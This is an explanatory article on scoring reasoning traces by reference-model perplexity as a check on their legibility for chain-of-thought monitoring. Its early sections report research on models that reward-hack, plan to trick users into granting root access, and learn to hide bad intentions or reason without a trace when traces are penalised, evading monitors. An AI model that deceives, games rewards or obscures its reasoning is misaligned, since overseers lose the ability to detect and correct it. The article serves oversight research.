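# Reference-model perplexity as a measure of naturalness in reasoning traces

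## What the score is and why anyone wants it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. If asked whether 391 is prime, the model may write a few hundred words in which it tries small divisors, makes a mistake, goes back, finds that 17 times 23 is 391, and then answers "no".

Reference-model perplexity measures how well a separate, fixed language model predicts a reasoning trace. The model assigns a probability to each token in turn, and the score combines those probabilities into one number, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. People hope the score tracks how natural the trace is, though they mean at least three different things by "natural".

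### Why people read traces

Interest in traces comes mostly from AI safety. A developer can watch an AI agent's actions for signs of harm, but actions often reveal a plan late or not at all. The trace may reveal it early. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) gives the example of a model writing that it intends to trick a user into granting root access (full control of a computer). A human or automated monitor can flag that sentence before the model acts.

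In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o read the traces that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote during programming tasks and look for reward hacking, which means earning the reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Reading the traces could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone, even though GPT-4o is a weaker model than o3-mini.

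Traces should reveal most on hard problems. A model can do only so much computation for each word it writes, so a long problem forces it to write down intermediate results and build on them. Emmons and colleagues caution that on an easy problem the trace may be a rationalisation with little connection to how the model got its answer. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend investing in monitoring traces but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and may not last.

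Monitoring a model through its reasoning trace fails if nobody can follow the text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for monitoring to work. The model must need a trace for complex reasoning, the trace must be in readable human language, it must match the computation behind the answer, the monitor must catch the harm that the trace reveals, and the trace must add something to what the actions already show. A score for wording bears only on the second condition. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a warning that its traces were substantially less useful for monitoring. One change, which no measure of wording would detect, was that the model could do many more tasks without a trace.

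### How training leaves the wording free

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes a common way to make a reasoning model. The developer first trains an existing model to imitate long worked solutions, then uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this second stage, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the attempts that ended in a right answer more probable and the others less probable.

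If the reward depends only on the answer, the wording of the reasoning can change during training. Suppose two attempts both find that 391 is 17 times 23, one in full sentences and the other in a private shorthand. They earn the same reward, so training strengthens both ways of writing. If the shorthand succeeds slightly more often, perhaps because it leaves room for more working, it will spread unless the developer adds something to keep the text close to ordinary English. Researchers call this change language drift.

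DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a mild example. Emmons and colleagues found that its traces occasionally switched to Chinese, whatever language the user had written in. Someone who reads only English couldn't follow those parts, even if the answer was correct. Some other models have produced traces that are even less like ordinary prose.

Developers are wary of shaping the trace during training, even to reward readability, which would be the obvious remedy. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in the trace pushes a model to hide bad intentions and keep the behaviour. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* repeats the company's commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the traces of its frontier models. A developer with these concerns wants a measure it can run on the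 traces periodically to see whether the wording is changing, without feeding the result back into the reward.

### Tokens, surprisal and perplexity

A language model splits text into tokens, such as short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. To score somebody else's text, one feeds the text in and records, at each position, the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

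The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is 0 for a token with probability 1 and rises as the probability falls. Logarithms are convenient because they turn the product of successive tokens' probabilities into a sum. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, describe it as a model's overall level of "surprise" at a particular output.

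The reference model is the fixed language model that supplies the probabilities. The calculation does not use the policy, which is the reinforcement learning term for the model that wrote the trace.

Suppose a reference model splits the sentence "So x is even." into five tokens. The probabilities below are invented, and the surprisals use natural logarithms.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
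| So | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| x | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| even | 0.04 | 3.219 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.223 |

The surprisals add up to 7.824. Dividing by five gives 1.565 per token, and the exponential of 1.565 is about 4.8, which is the sentence's perplexity under this reference model. The perplexity would be about the same if every token were one of five equally likely options. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when every token has probability 1.

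If "vantage" replaces "even" with a probability of one in 100,000, and the other four figures stay the same, the sum rises to 16.12, the average to 3.22 and the perplexity to 25. One odd word makes the score five times as high, but only because the sentence is so short. The same swap in a trace of a thousand tokens would raise its perplexity by less than one per cent. Because perplexity is based on an average, it responds far more to habits of wording than to single odd phrases. This is a drawback for oversight, since a single strange phrase may be the part worth reading.

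### Scoring a trace

For a trace with tokens r₁ to r_T, written in response to a problem q, the score is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(r_t | q, r₁, …, r_{t−1}) )

where p is the reference model's probability and the sum runs over the T tokens of the trace. Getting from the formula to a number takes four decisions.

1. **Choose the reference.** It can be a base model, which has learned only to predict text and has had no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. It can be a finished chat model, or the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. The choice settles what the trace is up against, and it has to stay the same for every trace in a comparison.
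2. **Decide whether the problem goes in as context.** With the problem in front, a trace that repeats its names and numbers gets them cheaply, and the score measures how well the trace continues from that problem. Without it (drop q from the formula), the first mention of each name costs a lot, and a trace on an unusual subject looks strange for reasons that have little to do with its wording.
3. **Sum over the trace tokens only.** The problem is somebody else's text, and the final answer is a separate piece of writing, addressed to the user. Including either one would blur the measurement. So would the markers that some models put around their reasoning.
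4. **Normalise.** A longer text has a larger total surprisal almost regardless of how it reads, so one divides by the number of tokens before taking the exponential. The alternative is to convert the total to bits and divide by the length in bytes. "So x is even." has 11.29 bits of surprisal over 13 bytes, or 0.87 bits per byte, a figure that does not depend on how many tokens the reference needed.

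Two people can make these decisions differently, get different scores for the same trace, and both be right, so a perplexity figure is nearly meaningless unless the decisions are reported with it.

The score is attractive mostly for practical reasons. It takes a single pass of the reference model over finished text, and the reference can be much smaller than the policy. It needs no human ratings or labelled examples, and can be computed automatically throughout training. It is also continuous, so it can show a shift of one per cent between two checkpoints.

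Shifts that small are hard to detect with a graded scale. Emmons and colleagues wrote a prompt with which any capable model can grade a trace for legibility, from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). Like perplexity, this method is cheap to run and needs no human raters. But when they graded five reasoning models on hard problems that the models had solved, the averages ran from 97.3 to 99.9 per cent of the maximum, and no trace scored below 2. These results are reassuring about those models, but with scores so close to the maximum, a gradual decline would barely show until it was fairly advanced.

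Perplexity allows finer distinctions than a grading scale, but it is harder to interpret. A grade of 2 means that some parts make sense and others don't, or that the languages are mixed. There is no such description for a perplexity of 25, and the score can change with the subject even when the writing stays equally clear.

Proposals for public reporting have so far tended towards graded scales. In its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends standard tests for the clarity, coherence and faithfulness of traces. Davies and Bearman want developers to disclose "naturalness" as one of five indicators. The July 2026 version of their proposal defined it as the share of reasoning tokens that count as human language, but the updated version uses a legibility score on a standard rubric instead. They do not prescribe a particular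 evaluation, so developers could also report a perplexity score alongside the rubric score.

### The perplexity of a model and the perplexity of a text

Anyone who followed AI news in late 2026 will have seen public arguments that used perplexity to compare models. That comparison runs several models over the same body of text and ranks them by how well they predict it. Reference-model perplexity uses the same arithmetic to rank texts, by running one fixed model over each of them.

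Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) started much of that argument. In it, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using the perplexity of base models to compare developers and inform shared safety standards, and published OpenAI's own figures. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, welcomed it as a natural quantity to set limits around. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), which collects such reactions, objects that the measure misses everything developers do after pretraining, and that scores vary with the dataset and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit on perplexity would miss. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed base-model perplexity still rose about half as fast as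 capability at the open-weight frontier.

OpenAI had already connected model perplexity with oversight in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November. The paper examined how several stages of development affect two proxies for monitorability, one of which is how well a model reasons without writing a trace. Lower base-model perplexity improved reasoning without a trace. OpenAI took this as one sign that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through what they write, though it acknowledged that the proxies are imperfect.

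Low perplexity in a model is bad for oversight because a model that predicts text very well may need to write less down. This is compatible with treating low perplexity in a trace as a good sign, since how much a model writes has no bearing on whether its writing is clear. Better predictors also give lower scores to most text, so switching to a newer reference model halfway through a study may make the traces appear more natural even though their text hasn't changed.

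### Three meanings of "natural"

"Naturalness" often means that a person can read the trace easily. Emmons and colleagues call this legibility, which is whether a human who shares the user's language can follow the reasoning, correct or not. Direct evidence comes from measuring how long people spend on each word, what they understand and how they rate the text. Grades from a prompted model can substitute for this evidence only to the extent that they agree with it.

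Naturalness can also mean that the trace resembles human writing. One can test this by scoring human and machine texts on similar subjects with the same reference model, then checking whether the two groups' scores differ and which group scores higher. A trace that resembles human writing may still be hard to read, since people also write difficult texts such as tax statutes.

Naturalness can also mean that a trace is close to how the model wrote before reinforcement learning. The relevant evidence then comes from training experiments and from traces of the same model at different stages of training. A trace can be natural in this sense and still be badly written, if the model wrote badly before reinforcement learning.

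Whether DeepSeek-R1's Chinese passages count as natural depends on which sense of the word is used. They are entirely unnatural for a user who reads only English, and a trace wholly in the wrong language gets a 0 on the legibility rubric of Emmons and colleagues. As human writing they may be fine, since many people do mathematics in Chinese. Whether they depart from the model's earlier habits depends on how often it switched languages before reinforcement learning, which can be determined only from its earlier traces. Their perplexity depends on the reference model. One trained on plenty of Chinese text would assign high surprisal to the switch itself and ordinary surprisal to the text that follows, while one trained almost entirely on English would assign high surprisal to the whole passage.

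## What the average estimates, in theory

Perplexity is computed for a single trace, but questions about training concern the policy that wrote it. To study the policy, researchers sample many traces and average their surprisal under the reference model. This average estimates the sum of the policy's entropy and its KL divergence from the reference, and only the KL divergence measures distance from the reference.

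### Entropy plus divergence

Write π(r) for the probability that the policy produces a whole trace r for some problem, and p(r) for the probability that the reference assigns to the same trace. Adding and subtracting log π(r) leaves the trace's surprisal unchanged:

−log p(r) = −log π(r) + [log π(r) − log p(r)]

Averaging both sides over traces sampled from the policy gives

average surprisal under the reference = H(π) + KL(π ‖ p)

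H(π) is the policy's entropy, the average surprisal of its traces under its own probabilities. It is high when the policy's traces vary widely and close to zero when the policy nearly always writes the same thing. KL(π ‖ p), the KL divergence from policy to reference, is how much higher a trace's surprisal is on average under the reference than under the policy. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models give every trace the same probability. Dividing both terms by the average number of tokens in a trace gives per-token figures, and the exponential of their sum is the perplexity.

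*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) points out that when models are compared on the same text, as described earlier, the text's entropy is constant and only the divergence can differ. But a policy's own traces change during training, and so does their entropy.

Suppose the reference is the policy before reinforcement learning, so the divergence starts at zero. The figures below are invented and are in nats per token (a nat is the unit of surprisal with natural logarithms).

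| | Entropy | Divergence | Sum | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.23 |
| After training | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.82 |

Perplexity has fallen even though the policy has moved away from where it started. Its outputs have become less varied, which lowers entropy by 0.5, while its divergence from the starting point has risen by only 0.3, so log perplexity drops by 0.2. Someone who plotted only perplexity would conclude that the traces had become more natural.

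Entropy has a large effect on perplexity because perplexity is exponential in it. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) note in *Generative Frontiers* that at a fixed divergence, half a nat less entropy cuts perplexity by 39 per cent. They studied three diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text in parallel, and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. Small changes in temperature could reverse the models' ranking while their entropies stayed within a plausible range. A policy can therefore get a better score without any training if it is sampled at a lower temperature, so comparisons between checkpoints need to use the same temperature.

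If perplexity and entropy move in opposite directions, the divergence must have moved in the same direction as perplexity. When both fall, as in the table, the divergence could have risen or fallen, and one has to subtract the entropy from the log perplexity to find out which.

Franca and Tong prove that the lowest possible score goes to a generator that always produces the single text the reference model rates most probable. A perfect copy of the reference model scores worse because it has the reference's full variety. Anyone who treats a lower score as better is therefore, in effect, preferring a policy that always writes the same trace to one that writes exactly like the reference.

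### Subtracting the policy's own log-probabilities

The identity shows how to separate the divergence from the entropy. Subtracting the reference's log-probability from the policy's for each sampled trace, then averaging over many traces, cancels the entropy and leaves an estimate of the divergence.

In the earlier example, the sentence "So x is even." had a total surprisal of 7.824 nats under the reference. Suppose the policy assigned "So" a probability of 0.20 instead of the reference's 0.10, assigned "even" 0.40 instead of 0.04, and matched the reference on the other three tokens. The surprisal under the policy is then 4.828 nats, and the difference is 2.996 nats, or about 0.6 per token. Most of the difference comes from "even", which is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference.

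Each sentence is one draw, and for some draws the difference is negative because the reference gives the text a higher probability than the policy does. An average over too few samples can therefore be negative, even though the true divergence can't be. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, describe this estimator as correct on average but very noisy. Their alternative uses the same samples but compares the two models' entire next-token distributions at each position, instead of only the probabilities of the sampled token. They prove that it is never noisier than the simple version.

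Computing perplexity under a reference model requires only the text of the traces. The subtraction also requires the policy's log-probability for every token, under the settings used for sampling, and the lower-variance estimator requires both models' full distributions over a shared vocabulary. A developer has these during training, but an outside researcher with a file of traces usually doesn't and can estimate only the sum.

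Even a clean estimate of the divergence doesn't isolate wording, since a policy that solves more problems must differ from its earlier self. But the minimum divergence this requires is small. Suppose the policy before training solves a problem 20 per cent of the time, and training produces a policy that writes only the successful traces, in their old proportions. Each of them is now five times as probable as before, so the divergence is log 5, or 1.6 nats for the whole trace. Over a thousand tokens that is 0.0016 per token, compared with 0.3 in the table. Even if the original success rate were one in a million, the figure would be only 0.014. Better accuracy alone therefore can't explain a divergence of 0.3 per token, though the divergence could reflect a new method of solving problems as easily as a new way of phrasing them.

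### The KL penalty in reinforcement learning

Many training set-ups already compute the corrected quantity, as a penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue and summarise text, and subtracted from each sample's reward

β × [log π(r) − log p(r)]

where p is the model before reinforcement learning and β sets the strength of the penalty. On average this subtracts β times the divergence from policy to reference. In a test where the reward was positive sentiment, letting the policy move further from p bought more reward and less natural samples.

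The penalty contains both log-probabilities for a reason. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that reward alone is maximised by a policy that writes only the highest-scoring text. Penalising surprisal under the reference and leaving out the policy's own term wouldn't help, because the best policy would still be one that always writes a single text. With the full penalty, the best policy gives each trace a probability proportional to

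p(r) × exp(reward / β)

When the reward depends only on the answer, all correct traces get the same multiplier, so their relative probabilities don't change. If the earlier policy wrote a given solution in full sentences ten times as often as in shorthand, and both versions reach the right answer, the ideal penalised policy keeps the ten-to-one ratio. Answer-only reward therefore doesn't have to change the wording if the penalty works as intended and training reaches the optimum.

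*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) lists language drift among the problems that the KL penalty should limit, then shows that common implementations optimise something else. If a program puts the plain log-difference directly into the training loss, its gradient averages zero, so it adds noise but no systematic pull towards the reference model. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, uses a different estimator in the loss, and its gradient is biased too. Both estimators are still sound for measuring the divergence. A KL coefficient in a training report is therefore weak evidence that the wording changed little, but a logged value of the divergence is good evidence of whether it did, if the reference model is known.

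### Which way the divergence runs

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The score contains the divergence from policy to reference, which averages over what the policy writes. The opposite divergence averages over what the reference writes and depends on how probable the policy makes that text. Papers label the two directions inconsistently. Shah and colleagues follow common practice in calling the policy-to-reference direction "reverse", while *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls the same formula "forward". Naming the distribution that supplies the samples is safer.

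The difference matters because the main theoretical work on language drift uses the opposite direction. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) defines drift as the KL divergence from human language to the policy, averaged over prompts. Human language here is an unknown but fixed distribution over prompts, traces and answers. A policy therefore drifts to the extent that it assigns low probability to text people would write.

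Two hypothetical policies show how much the measures can differ. In this example, people solve a certain kind of problem in prose half the time and in bare equations the other half. The first policy uses prose only once in a million attempts and equations the rest of the time, but writes both the way people do. The second writes as people do half the time and otherwise produces a fixed string of gibberish that a person would write once in a billion attempts. The divergences are in nats per trace.

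| Policy | From policy to human language | From human language to policy |
|---|---|---|
| Almost always equations | 0.69 | 6.2 |
| Half gibberish | 9.7 | 0.69 |

By Sullivan and Koller's definition, the policy that writes ordinary equations has drifted nine times as far as the one whose traces are half gibberish. If it stopped writing prose entirely, its drift would be infinite, even though its traces would still be easy to read. The direction of divergence included in the score is arguably more useful for monitoring, because a monitor sees only what the policy writes, not what it has stopped writing.

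The two directions also behave differently in real training. *ARMOR* (2026) tracks both during continued reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. A penalty on the policy-to-reference divergence did not stop the policy from dropping valid ways of reasoning, and the reference-to-policy divergence rose much higher as this happened.

Scoring traces under a reference therefore can't estimate drift in Sullivan and Koller's sense, however good the reference or large the sample. Estimating it would require using the policy to score human-written solutions to the same problems. The average surprisal would then equal the entropy of the human text plus the drift. That entropy is unknown, but it doesn't change between checkpoints, so a rise of 0.1 nats in average surprisal would mean 0.1 nats more drift. Suitable text is hard to find because people publish polished solutions far more often than they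 write down all the thinking that led to them.

### What Sullivan and Koller prove

The three theorems share some assumptions. Vocabulary and text lengths are finite. Human language, the fine-tuning data and every model assign a nonzero probability to every possible combination of trace and answer. The answer key also assigns every answer a nonzero probability, but these probabilities are not all equal. The reinforcement learning reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and a training run is any sequence of policies in which the expected reward never falls.

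**Reinforcement learning on answers permits unlimited drift.** For any starting policy and any size of drift, there is a training run that drifts further without reward ever falling. The proof blends the starting policy with one that always writes the least human-like trace possible and then gives the best answer. As the blend shifts towards the second policy, reward never falls and drift grows without limit. The proof would also work with the most ordinary trace, because drift grows without limit as all the other traces disappear. Perplexity under a good model of human language would be very high for the least human-like trace and very low for the most ordinary one.

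**Supervised fine-tuning permits only limited drift.** A supervised fine-tuning run here means any sequence of models whose fit to a fixed set of example solutions never gets worse. The examples lie at a fixed distance from human language, so a model that keeps fitting them at least as well as it did at the start can drift only a finite distance from it. That limit depends on the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the fine-tuning data. For texts of a thousand tokens, this ratio can be extremely large, so the limit may be too.

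Any finite cap on drift lowers the maximum expected reward, and loosening the cap always raises it. The best policy gives only the best answer, while human language, by assumption, sometimes contains other answers. Making those answers impossible is infinite drift by definition, so no finite cap allows it.

The last theorem is much weaker than a proof that capable models must become unreadable, though it sounds like one. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all the drift may be in the answers, with the traces unchanged. They reply that if a trace that leads people to a wrong answer now precedes the right one, its meaning has drifted. That is a fair point about meaning, but a score for wording would be the same before and after.

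The drift needed for high reward may also be very small. If people get a problem right 20 per cent of the time, a policy that gets it right 99.9 per cent of the time and otherwise writes as they do has a drift of about 5 nats for the whole response. The drift is infinite only at perfect accuracy. Measured in the score's direction, the drift at perfect accuracy is log 5, the same 1.6 nats as before. The conclusion that maximum reward needs unlimited drift therefore depends on the direction in which drift is measured.

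Sullivan and Koller say that the theorems don't establish how much drift a real run needs, that the amount probably depends on the task, and that a particular fine-tuning run could drift more than a particular reinforcement learning run. The proofs don't describe a learning algorithm, so they can't show which of the permitted runs will happen. Sullivan and Koller also cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. Their own explanation for drift, that it accompanies the discovery of new behaviour on unfamiliar tasks, is a hypothesis that they test separately in experiments with small models.

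### Why very low surprisal is suspicious

If a policy is identical to the reference model, its divergence from the reference is zero. By the identity, the average negative log-probability of its traces under the reference should then equal the reference's entropy, and each long trace should fall close to that value. Information theorists call samples that do so typical.

*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The most likely single sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect the coin, because there are so many sequences with about 60 heads that one of them nearly always comes up. The entropy is 0.673 nats per flip, which is a perplexity of 1.96, and about 95 per cent of the sequences the coin produces have perplexities between 1.88 and 2.04. All heads has the lowest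 possible perplexity, 1.67, and the coin produces it less than once in 10²² attempts.

The classical theorem assumes a kind of statistical regularity that language models lack. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove a version without that assumption. At each position in a text, a model's next-token distribution has an entropy, which is the expected surprisal at that position. As a text generated by the model gets longer, its average surprisal converges to the average of these entropies. When they generated text with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B and scored it with the same model, the surprisal stayed within two standard deviations of the expected value in every case they plotted.

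Text from other sources had surprisal several standard deviations from the expected value under Llama. It was too high for a *Harper's Magazine* article and an essay by another company's model, and too low for excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, which Llama had memorised. In the *Alice* excerpt, the expected surprisal was only 0.11 bits per token, and the actual figure was lower still. These low scores reflect Llama's training data rather than the quality of the prose, and a memorised licence agreement would score just as low.

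This comparison takes little extra computation on reasoning traces, since the pass that scores a trace also yields the reference model's next-token distributions. Its serious weakness is that it can miss repetition. When a text falls into a loop, the expected surprisal drops along with the actual surprisal, so the two can still agree. Mudireddy and colleagues observed that their longest generated texts were often repetitive and ungrammatical but still passed the comparison.

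A fixed band avoids that problem. To set it, one uses the same reference to score traces on the same problems that are known to be natural, such as those the policy wrote before reinforcement learning, and records the range. Later traces are suspect if they fall above or below that range. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) similarly proposes that text seems human to readers when its surprisal is near the entropy of natural language, and unnatural when it is well above or below.

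Suppose that the earlier traces in the example that began with a perplexity of 2.23 mostly scored between 2.0 and 2.5. The later figure of 1.82 is below that range, so it now looks like a warning rather than an improvement. But a policy whose entropy fell to 0.5 while its divergence rose to 0.3 would score 2.23 again, in the middle of the range, and the change would be visible only in its own log-probabilities.

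## How tokenizers and length change the number

A normal range for perplexity, such as the 2.0 to 2.5 in the last example, holds only for one reference model with one tokenizer, and only for traces of similar length and layout. A different tokenizer, a longer trace or longer sentences can move the score well outside that range even when the wording is just as natural.

### One text, two perplexities

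Suppose two reference models predict a 1,000-byte text equally well, each assigning it a total surprisal of 500 nats. The first splits the text into 250 tokens, which gives an average of 2.0 nats per token and a perplexity of 7.4. The second splits it into 200 longer tokens, which gives an average of 2.5 nats and a perplexity of 12.2. The second perplexity is higher only because the same total is divided among fewer tokens, which is why *Objective vs. Search* (2026) calls token-level perplexity biased against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

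This bias can be larger than the differences people want to measure. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) compares 50 small GPT-2 models, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes, on translations of the same sentences. A tokenizer with a small vocabulary cuts text into more tokens, and the small-vocabulary models ranked best on perplexity regardless of language. Perplexity tended to fall as token count rose, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

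Using one reference model avoids comparisons between tokenizers, but its tokenizer still breaks some text into more tokens than other text. Text in a script absent from the model's training data may break into single bytes, and *Apples to Apples?* points out that the longer sequence lowers perplexity even though the model hasn't learned the language. Suppose an English tokenizer breaks a Chinese character into three bytes with surprisals of 5, 2.5 and 1.5 nats, while a multilingual tokenizer uses one token with a surprisal of 8 nats. The multilingual model predicts the character slightly better, with a total surprisal of 8 nats against 9, but its perplexity is 2,981 and the English model's is 20. An English reference model might therefore give DeepSeek-R1's Chinese passages a high total surprisal but a fairly ordinary perplexity.

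### Dividing by bytes, characters or words

Bits per byte removes the dependence on token count. In the first example, 500 nats is 721 bits, so both models score 0.72 bits per byte. *zip2zip* (2025) reports an equivalent figure, byte-level perplexity, which is the nth root of ordinary perplexity, where n is the average number of bytes per token. For the two models in the example, the fourth root of 7.4 and the fifth root of 12.2 are both 1.65.

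The byte count has to match the text that the model scored. If someone scores the first 4,000 bytes of a 40,000-byte trace and divides by the full length, the result is a tenth of the true figure. *TokEval* (2026) warns against this mistake. It also counts the bytes of the original text rather than the decoded text, because some tokenizers alter characters in ways that change the length.

Dividing by words also removes the effect of the token count. If the 1,000-byte text has 160 words, both models average 3.125 nats per word, which is a word-level perplexity of 22.8. *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) describes word-level figures as easier for people to interpret. But many languages don't put spaces between words, as *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) notes, and the word count of mathematical notation depends on its spacing, so "x<=5" counts as one word and "x <= 5" as three.

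Symbols also distort scores per byte and per character. UTF-8, the standard encoding, uses one byte for a digit or an unaccented Latin letter and up to four for other characters. Here are three ways to write the same inequality, assuming for illustration that each has a total surprisal of 6 bits.

| Spelling | Bytes | Characters | Bits per byte | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x ≤ 5` | 7 | 5 | 0.86 | 1.20 |
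| `x <= 5` | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| `x \leq 5` | 8 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If a policy switched from the typesetting command in the last row to the single symbol in the first, it would score worse on both measures, even though the reference model predicts the two equally well.

Languages differ for the same reason. English takes about one byte per character, Arabic two, and Chinese and Hindi three, according to *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026). Chinese text uses fewer characters, which offsets this, as *A Bit of a Problem* (2024) notes. In the translations that *Apples to Apples?* used, Chinese was short in bytes as well as characters, so the Chinese models ranked last on both measures. Across the ten languages, the rank correlation between bits per byte and length in bytes was −0.94.

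*Apples to Apples?* recommends comparing total surprisal on translations of the same content, without dividing by length. These totals had no significant correlation with length in bytes, characters or tokens. The method is poorly suited to reasoning traces, because traces don't come with translations and the total grows with every sentence the policy adds. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, object even to comparing translations, since two wordings of one meaning can score differently. In their hypothetical example, a Spanish question has a perplexity of 20, while the English versions "Do you know how to play chess" and "Can you play chess" have perplexities of 22 and 18, so the choice of English wording determines which language scores lower. Sensitivity to paraphrase is a problem when comparing languages, but it is necessary in a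 measure of wording. It is safer to compare traces within one language and treat mixed-language traces separately.

### What bits per byte still owes to the tokenizer

Bits per byte can depend on the tokenizer, although researchers often describe it as independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, tested this with untrained models that gave every token the same probability. Bits per byte is the number of tokens per byte times the number of bits per token. A larger vocabulary lowers the first factor and raises the second, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, the untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000. Two published tokenizers both had a vocabulary of 200,000, but one could join words into a single token. Their scores differed by 0.88 bits per byte, which is more than the entire score of 0.72 in the earlier example.

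Tokenizers learn their vocabularies from data, and common strings become single tokens, so even an untrained model that chooses uniformly among tokens gives common text a higher probability than rare text. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that whenever untrained models make different predictions under two tokenizers, no measure can have all three of these properties: only the true distribution gets the best expected score, identical predictions get identical scores, and untrained models get equal scores. Bits per byte lacks the third property, so it can give untrained models different scores.

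One alternative, the unigram-normalised loss, takes each token's surprisal and subtracts the surprisal implied by the token's frequency alone. Its supporters had reported a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that the correlation came almost entirely from pooling small and large models, and that it fell to 0.057 once they removed the average for each model size. This loss measures how much context improves a model's predictions rather than how much probability the model assigns to the text.

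Comparing two references in bits per byte therefore also compares their tokenizers. Ranking traces under one reference reduces this problem, though the tokenizer still gives a larger advantage to text that resembles its training data. *Ask a Local* (2025), which combines perplexities from several models to detect false statements, rescales each model's perplexities so that those for the question's words have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It excludes the first few tokens from that calculation because their perplexity tends to be high. The problem statement could provide the same kind of baseline for traces.

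### One string, many token sequences

A vocabulary usually contains both a word and its pieces. "The" can be one token, or "T" followed by "he", and the number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes. A tokenizer always picks one, the canonical sequence, and perplexity is normally computed from only that sequence. The model's probability for the string is the sum over all the sequences, so the usual perplexity is slightly too high.

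Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, estimated the error from scoring only one tokenisation. They trained a model on news, sampled 128 token sequences for each test document and combined the probabilities. This lowered perplexity by about 0.3 per cent on unseen news and by up to 1.9 per cent on scientific abstracts. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) also found that the canonical sequence's probability is very close to the total over all tokenisations. The error is therefore negligible for ordinary text. But in Cao and Rimell's results it was largest on text unlike the training data, so it may inflate the perplexity of strange traces most. An error of 1.9 per cent is also larger than some of the shifts between checkpoints that we would want to detect.

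The choice of token sequence has a much larger effect on individual words. In the unseen news, words that later recurred had an average surprisal of 4.19 at their first appearance. The average fell to 2.59 when a word recurred as the same tokens, because the model could copy it, and rose to 16.69 when the word recurred as different tokens.

A policy sometimes samples such unusual sequences itself, for example "T" and then "he". If software stores the trace as text and tokenizes it again, the result is "The", a token the policy never produced. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* explains how this causes mismatches in training. vLLM's remedy is a server option that returns the exact tokens along with the text. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* proposes designing training so that it never re-encodes decoded tokens.

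That rule applies to the subtraction described earlier, which uses the policy's and the reference's log-probabilities to estimate the divergence between the two models. Both must score the tokens that the policy sampled, or the difference will reflect how the text was split into tokens as well as how it was worded. The rule doesn't apply to scoring with an unrelated reference, which has its own vocabulary and must tokenize the text again.

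Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often re-encoding changes the tokens a model produced. They sampled eight attempts at each of 256 problems from four models, in three settings. Re-encoding changed up to 5.2 per cent of the attempts but never more than 0.08 per cent of the tokens. Most changes merged tokens that the model had produced separately, and others moved a boundary, as when "H" and "AVING" became "HAV" and "ING". In Cao and Rimell's news data, the gap in surprisal between familiar and unfamiliar spellings of a repeated word was roughly 14 nats. If each affected token had that much extra surprisal, the average would rise by at most 0.011 nats and perplexity by about one per cent. The tasks were three-digit addition and grade-school word problems, so the rate of changes could be higher in long or garbled traces.

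### Spaces and neighbouring words

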